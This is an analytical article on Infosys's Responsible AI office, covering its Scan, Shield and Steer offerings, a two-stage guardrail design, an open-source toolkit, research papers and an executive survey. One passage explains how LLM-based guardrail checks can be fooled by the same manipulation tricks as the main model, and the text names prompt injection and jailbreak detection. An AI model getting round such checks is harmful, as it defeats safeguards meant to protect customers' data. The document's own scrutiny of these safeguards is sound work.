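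The evidence on the other side is mostly about incentives. Nanaiah's published duties all serve customers, as does much of Srinivasan's work. At a company event in July 2026, Ahmed received a bronze award for "Thought Leadership", which Infosys linked to his contributions to "Delivery Excellence" and the office's growing impact. Such work is reasonable to reward, but rewarding it is different from rewarding someone for stopping a bad project. Infosys hasn't said whether the office's staff have sales targets or who sets their pay, and it has published no example of the office turning work away. The office may well do so in private, since clients would be unlikely to want refusals made public.

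On balance, the office looks more like part of the business than an independent control function. Balakrishna's role, the Topaz name and the client work all suggest this, though only an organisation chart could settle it. Infosys could make the office more independent without giving up the client work. It already promotes data privacy as "a key differentiator" in the market while giving the Data Privacy Office a direct line to top management and a route to the board. Under the same arrangement, an assessor who objected to the insurer's agent could take the objection to top management or the board.

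## What the office offers clients and the public

Most of the office's client work relates to the Responsible AI Suite of February 2024. The suite has three parts, together called AI3S: Scan finds risks and legal duties, Shield provides technical protection, and Steer offers advice on governance. The office built AI3S itself, according to *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), a survey report from the company's research arm, the Infosys Knowledge Institute.

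### Scan, Shield and Steer

The best-known Scan service is the Watchtower, which monitors new threats, vulnerabilities and legal obligations. For example, in May 2026 Colorado passed a law that requires chatbot operators to identify their bots as AI, protect users under 18 and have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty from January 2027. If a hospital group in Colorado runs a chatbot for patients, the Watchtower should alert it to the law well before then. Infosys hasn't explained how the service matches a new law to a client's systems, which is harder than listing new laws.

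Shield's Gen AI Guardrails check what users send to a model and what the model sends back. The hospital could use them to stop the chatbot from revealing one patient's records to another.

Through Steer, Infosys helps clients set up their own responsible AI practice. The Knowledge Institute recommends a central office that sets policy and risk limits, with specialists placed in the team that runs the company's AI platform. AI agents on that platform can reach only approved data and systems. At the hospital, the central office might bar chatbots from recommending doses, and the platform team would build one restriction that applies to every chatbot.

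The catalogue looks longer in 2026 than it did at the launch:

| Part | Examples Infosys gave in February 2024 | Offerings Infosys listed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Watchtower | Watchtower; maturity and risk assessments and audits; Control Center; regulation readiness consulting |
| Shield | Gen AI Guardrails | Gen AI Guardrails; Responsible AI Toolkit; AI Model Security; Responsible AI Gateway |
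| Steer | AI strategy, legal consultation, contract reviews | Strategic advice; setting up a responsible AI practice; AI crisis management |

Some offerings on the 2026 list may not be new, because Infosys said in 2024 that the suite had more than ten but named only a few. The open-source toolkit is definitely an addition. The Gateway seems to have begun as software for Infosys's own project reviews. Legal consultation and contract reviews no longer have their own entries, though clients may still get them as part of another service.

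### One prompt through the guardrails

Infosys' undated article *How LLM guardrails safeguard your enterprise AI journey* includes a design from the office that puts one check before the AI model and another after it. If a bank employee asked an AI assistant to write to Meera Shah, account number 40718, and explain why the bank refused her a loan, the first check would examine the request and the second would examine the model's draft letter.

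The first check looks for sensitive data, restricted topics, abusive language and attempts to manipulate the model. In this case, it should find the name and account number. The bank could block the request, ask the employee to rephrase it, or redact the personal details. Redaction would work best because the model can write a good letter to "Customer A".

The model then writes its answer. If it has access to the bank's files, it may look up the reasons for the refusal and also find the income of Shah's husband, who applied with her. The second check scans the draft for leaked data, harmful content and policy violations, and should remove the husband's income. The bank's software would then have to put Shah's name back, a step that Infosys doesn't describe.

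Either check can use templates, classifiers or both. In a template-based check, a language model reads the text and a written policy, then judges whether the text breaks the policy. Such a check can take intent into account, so it could flag a request for a list of recently divorced customers even though the request contains no personal data. But it is slower and costs more, and the tricks that work on the main model may also work on it, since language models don't reliably separate instructions from other text. If the checking model runs on another company's servers, Shah's details also leave the bank before they are masked, so the bank should run a local check for personal data first.

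A model-based check uses a classifier, a smaller program trained to sort text into categories such as "toxic" or "personal data". It is faster and can learn a particular industry's vocabulary, but it can miss rare or unfamiliar cases, such as a surname that is also an ordinary word. Infosys correctly warns of this weakness but attributes it to predicting the next word, which chatbots do and classifiers do not.

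Infosys recommends using both methods where cost and speed allow. The second check helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each check missed 5% of names and their errors were unrelated, about one name in 400 would get past both. The second check would probably miss the same names as the first if the bank used the same classifier for both. Infosys doesn't publish miss rates or how often the guardrails block harmless requests.

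### The open-source toolkit

On 26 February 2025 Infosys released its Responsible AI Toolkit on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Infosys chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code, including in commercial products. Developers connect the toolkit to their own software and use the functions they need.

The toolkit's security functions detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), and can simulate attacks. The privacy functions find and mask personal information in text, office documents, pictures and medical scans. The safety functions cover profanity, toxicity and obscene images. The fairness functions compare a model's results across groups and check text for stereotypes. For conventional models, the explainability functions can estimate how much each input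 contributed to a result, such as the effect of income or postcode on a loan refusal. If the model is a language model, they prompt it for step-by-step reasoning.

Outsiders can therefore test the code themselves. A researcher could, for example, run a thousand invented Indian names through the privacy functions and count how many the functions miss. Infosys says start-ups, clients, universities and government bodies tried the toolkit before its release, and calls those tests "a resounding success", but gives no results.

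Infosys also says the toolkit supports all AI models and integrates easily with every cloud provider. But according to SourcePulse's *Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit*, an automated summary of the code, the toolkit works best with OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and users of other language models have to change its settings.

In July 2026, Infosys (2026) still described version 3.0.0 of the toolkit as the "next release". Planned features included bulk safety checks on documents and new ways of explaining a model's decisions. Infosys was also training a single model to do all the moderation checks. That might make the guardrails faster, but a blind spot in the model could affect every check.

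There is little public evidence that outsiders use the toolkit. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit* listed 263 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 54 copies made by other users. By about May 2026, SourcePulse counted 274 stars and no problems reported with the code in the previous 30 days. The section for users' experiences is empty in the OECD's *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools. The OECD says it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. Companies can use open-source code without telling anyone, so the true number of users could be much higher, but the toolkit doesn't seem to have attracted an active community.

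### BELL and VISTA

The office's researchers have also published methods for explaining language models. *BELL* (Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) compares how well seven models explain their answers to maths questions under five prompting techniques. Chain-of-Thought asks the model to reason in steps, while Thread-of-Thought has it break a long or messy text into parts. Two more techniques are versions of these in which the model also reads the question a second time. The fifth has the model write questions to check its own draft.

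The researchers scored each explanation by averaging three measures:

score = (coherence + uncertainty + similarity) / 3

Coherence measures how logically the parts of the explanation connect, and similarity measures how close its meaning is to a reference answer. The formula adds uncertainty, which would reward higher values, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale. Each model's final score also depends on how often it made things up. GPT-4 came first with 87.78, followed by Google's Gemma-2 9B with 84.15 and Mistral 7B with 83.64. The smallest model, Llama-3.2 1B, came last with 76.55.

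GPT-4's lead is hard to interpret because the reference answers came from GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Models get credit for sounding like those answers, which gives GPT-4 an obvious advantage. BELL also doesn't test whether an explanation is true, which is more important to someone who needs to know why an AI system made a decision. A model could reach an answer by a shortcut, write a tidy derivation it never used, and still score well.

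Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tried to measure which words in a prompt matter most. Their method turns each word into a list of 50 numbers and adds the lists together. It then removes one word at a time and scores that word by multiplying three measures of how the total changes, in direction, in length, and across the individual numbers. In the example "The AI system processes natural language effectively", the word "AI" scores 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018.

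These scores can't have come from the method. Removing each of the seven words in turn gives seven shorter totals, which must add up to six times the original. But the direction scores for five of the words imply that removing any one of them leaves a total pointing away from the original, and seven totals with these scores couldn't add up to that. The researchers presumably made up the numbers for illustration.

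VISTA's larger problem is that it never uses the language model, although Infosys advertises it as showing "which words matter most to an AI model's response". It uses GloVe, an older set of fixed word values, so it would give the same result whichever model received the prompt. The basic score also ignores word order, so each word scores the same in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". An extension takes word position into account, but the researchers train it on rankings from the basic score. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their word values ignore context and that the method does not model how words interact. They report no test against a benchmark.

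### Public work

When Infosys launched the suite, it also announced a Responsible AI Coalition of start-ups, cloud providers and other technology companies, with a working group of academics, policymakers and industry leaders to help set new standards. The announcement named no members. The coalition isn't listed among the activities in the June and July 2026 scans, and Infosys seems to have pursued the same aims mostly through other organisations.

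The office's most regular public work is the monthly Market Scan Report. Infosys published an anniversary edition in January 2026, with more than 40 pages on laws, incidents, new models and research. Abhishek Singh, the civil servant in charge of the government's IndiaAI Mission, who had earlier praised the toolkit, wrote the guest article. In April Infosys led instead with its own team's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws on a large scale. By June the report was down to 23 pages and gave more space to advice for companies.

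The advice can be useful. In June Infosys reported that the accounting firm KPMG had withdrawn a report on AI agents after several organisations disputed case studies about them, and that a research firm could verify only five of the report's 45 citations. Infosys recommended that a named person check and approve any AI-assisted report before publication.

The same issue contained some errors. Infosys wrote in the summary that an EU ban on AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images was "now active", but wrote three pages later that EU governments still had to approve the change. In the summary, Infosys also described guidance from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, as "binding", although the board had only published a draft for consultation. Infosys warns that the scan is not legal advice.

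Staff take part in policy discussions, in addition to Ahmed's and Srinivasan's work on standards committees. In June 2026 Tewari spoke at an OECD workshop on the Hiroshima reporting framework and joined a closed consultation in New Delhi held by the UN human rights office and Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association. At the consultation, he discussed how companies should look for human rights risks and handle complaints. In July Ahmed joined panels and private discussions at a UN summit in Geneva. Infosys expected the New Delhi meeting to influence the UN's work on AI, but the influence of closed meetings is hard to verify.

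Another June event, in Ottawa, was closer to the company's commercial interests. Jaibharath Ganesan of the office and a colleague from Infosys Public Services told Canadian government buyers to judge suppliers on evidence and write responsible AI standards into contracts. This is good advice, and buyers who followed it strictly would ask Infosys for the error rates it hasn't published. It also favours large suppliers that already have certificates and governance staff.

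### The August 2025 survey

Infosys published its broadest argument for responsible AI offices in August 2025. The Knowledge Institute surveyed 1,502 senior executives online in March and April of that year. They worked in seven countries in North America, Europe and Australasia, at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The institute also interviewed other executives. Its report gives their number as 15, but the Infosys press release, *As Agentic AI Gains Traction, 86% of Enterprises Anticipate Heightened Risks* (2025), gives it as 40.

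The headline figure of 86% covers only the 611 surveyed executives who had heard of agentic AI. About 525 of them, or 35% of the full sample, expected it to bring new risks and compliance problems.

The other headline finding was that only 2% of companies, 25 in all, fully met the standards Infosys wrote, which cover trust, risk reduction, governance and sustainability. On safety, for instance, a company needed at least five of seven measures, such as human oversight and continuous monitoring, and only 4% had that many. A company could also fall short on AI's environmental impact, which has little to do with safety. The 2% figure therefore depends heavily on how demanding Infosys made its standards.

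Infosys says these 25 "leaders" lost 39% less to AI incidents than companies lower on the scale, at $10,700 per AI project compared with $17,600. With so few leaders, one or two unusual companies could change that average considerably. The leaders rated the severity of their incidents at 3.9 out of 7, barely below the next group's 4.0, though that group met only about three-quarters of the standards. The lowest large group averaged 4.7. If better practice causes the difference, most of the reduction in severity comes before a company meets every standard.

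However, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. The Knowledge Institute plausibly suggests that this is because larger teams oversee more projects and notice more incidents. The leaders' lower losses could also have another cause, such as better overall management, and the institute acknowledges that its results are correlations.

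In the press release, Infosys also advised companies to create a central responsible AI office with tools "like Infosys' AI3S". Infosys sells both the tools and help setting up such an office, and Ahmed, Nanaiah and Srinivasan all contributed to the report. The advice may still be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it because it didn't compare companies that had such an office with similar companies that didn't.

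### The case for buying

HFS Research said that letting Infosys define what counts as fair is a pragmatic way for a company to speed up AI projects, but that executives should "continue to own how they describe and measure" fairness.

Two fairness standards, equalized odds and statistical parity, can conflict. Equalized odds requires equal error rates for both groups, while statistical parity requires equal approval rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A model that predicted this perfectly would approve exactly those people. It would satisfy equalized odds but not statistical parity, because it would approve 60% of men and only 40% of women. If the bank approved 50 of each, it would have to refuse at least ten men who would have repaid and lend to at least ten women who wouldn't.

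The toolkit includes methods based on both standards, but software can't determine which one the bank should use. That choice depends on the law, how much loss the bank will accept and its view of why the two groups differ. Infosys can do the calculations, but the bank should make the choice itself and record its reasons, because it would have to defend that choice to regulators and customers.

Buying makes more sense for the routine work, such as tracking laws in many countries, updating guardrails as attacks change and training staff. A company with few specialists would struggle to do this alone. A paid contract can also make Infosys responsible for some failures, whereas the free toolkit comes without any warranty under its MIT licence.

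The survey allows a rough check on the cost. Companies already spent about 25% of their AI budgets on responsible AI, while direct losses from AI incidents came to about 8%. That is a reason to start small, though it doesn't prove they spent too much, since the losses exclude fines, reputational damage and whatever the spending prevented. A bank could run the free toolkit on its own past prompts, count the names it missed and the harmless requests it blocked, then ask Infosys to show how much better the paid version does on the same prompts.
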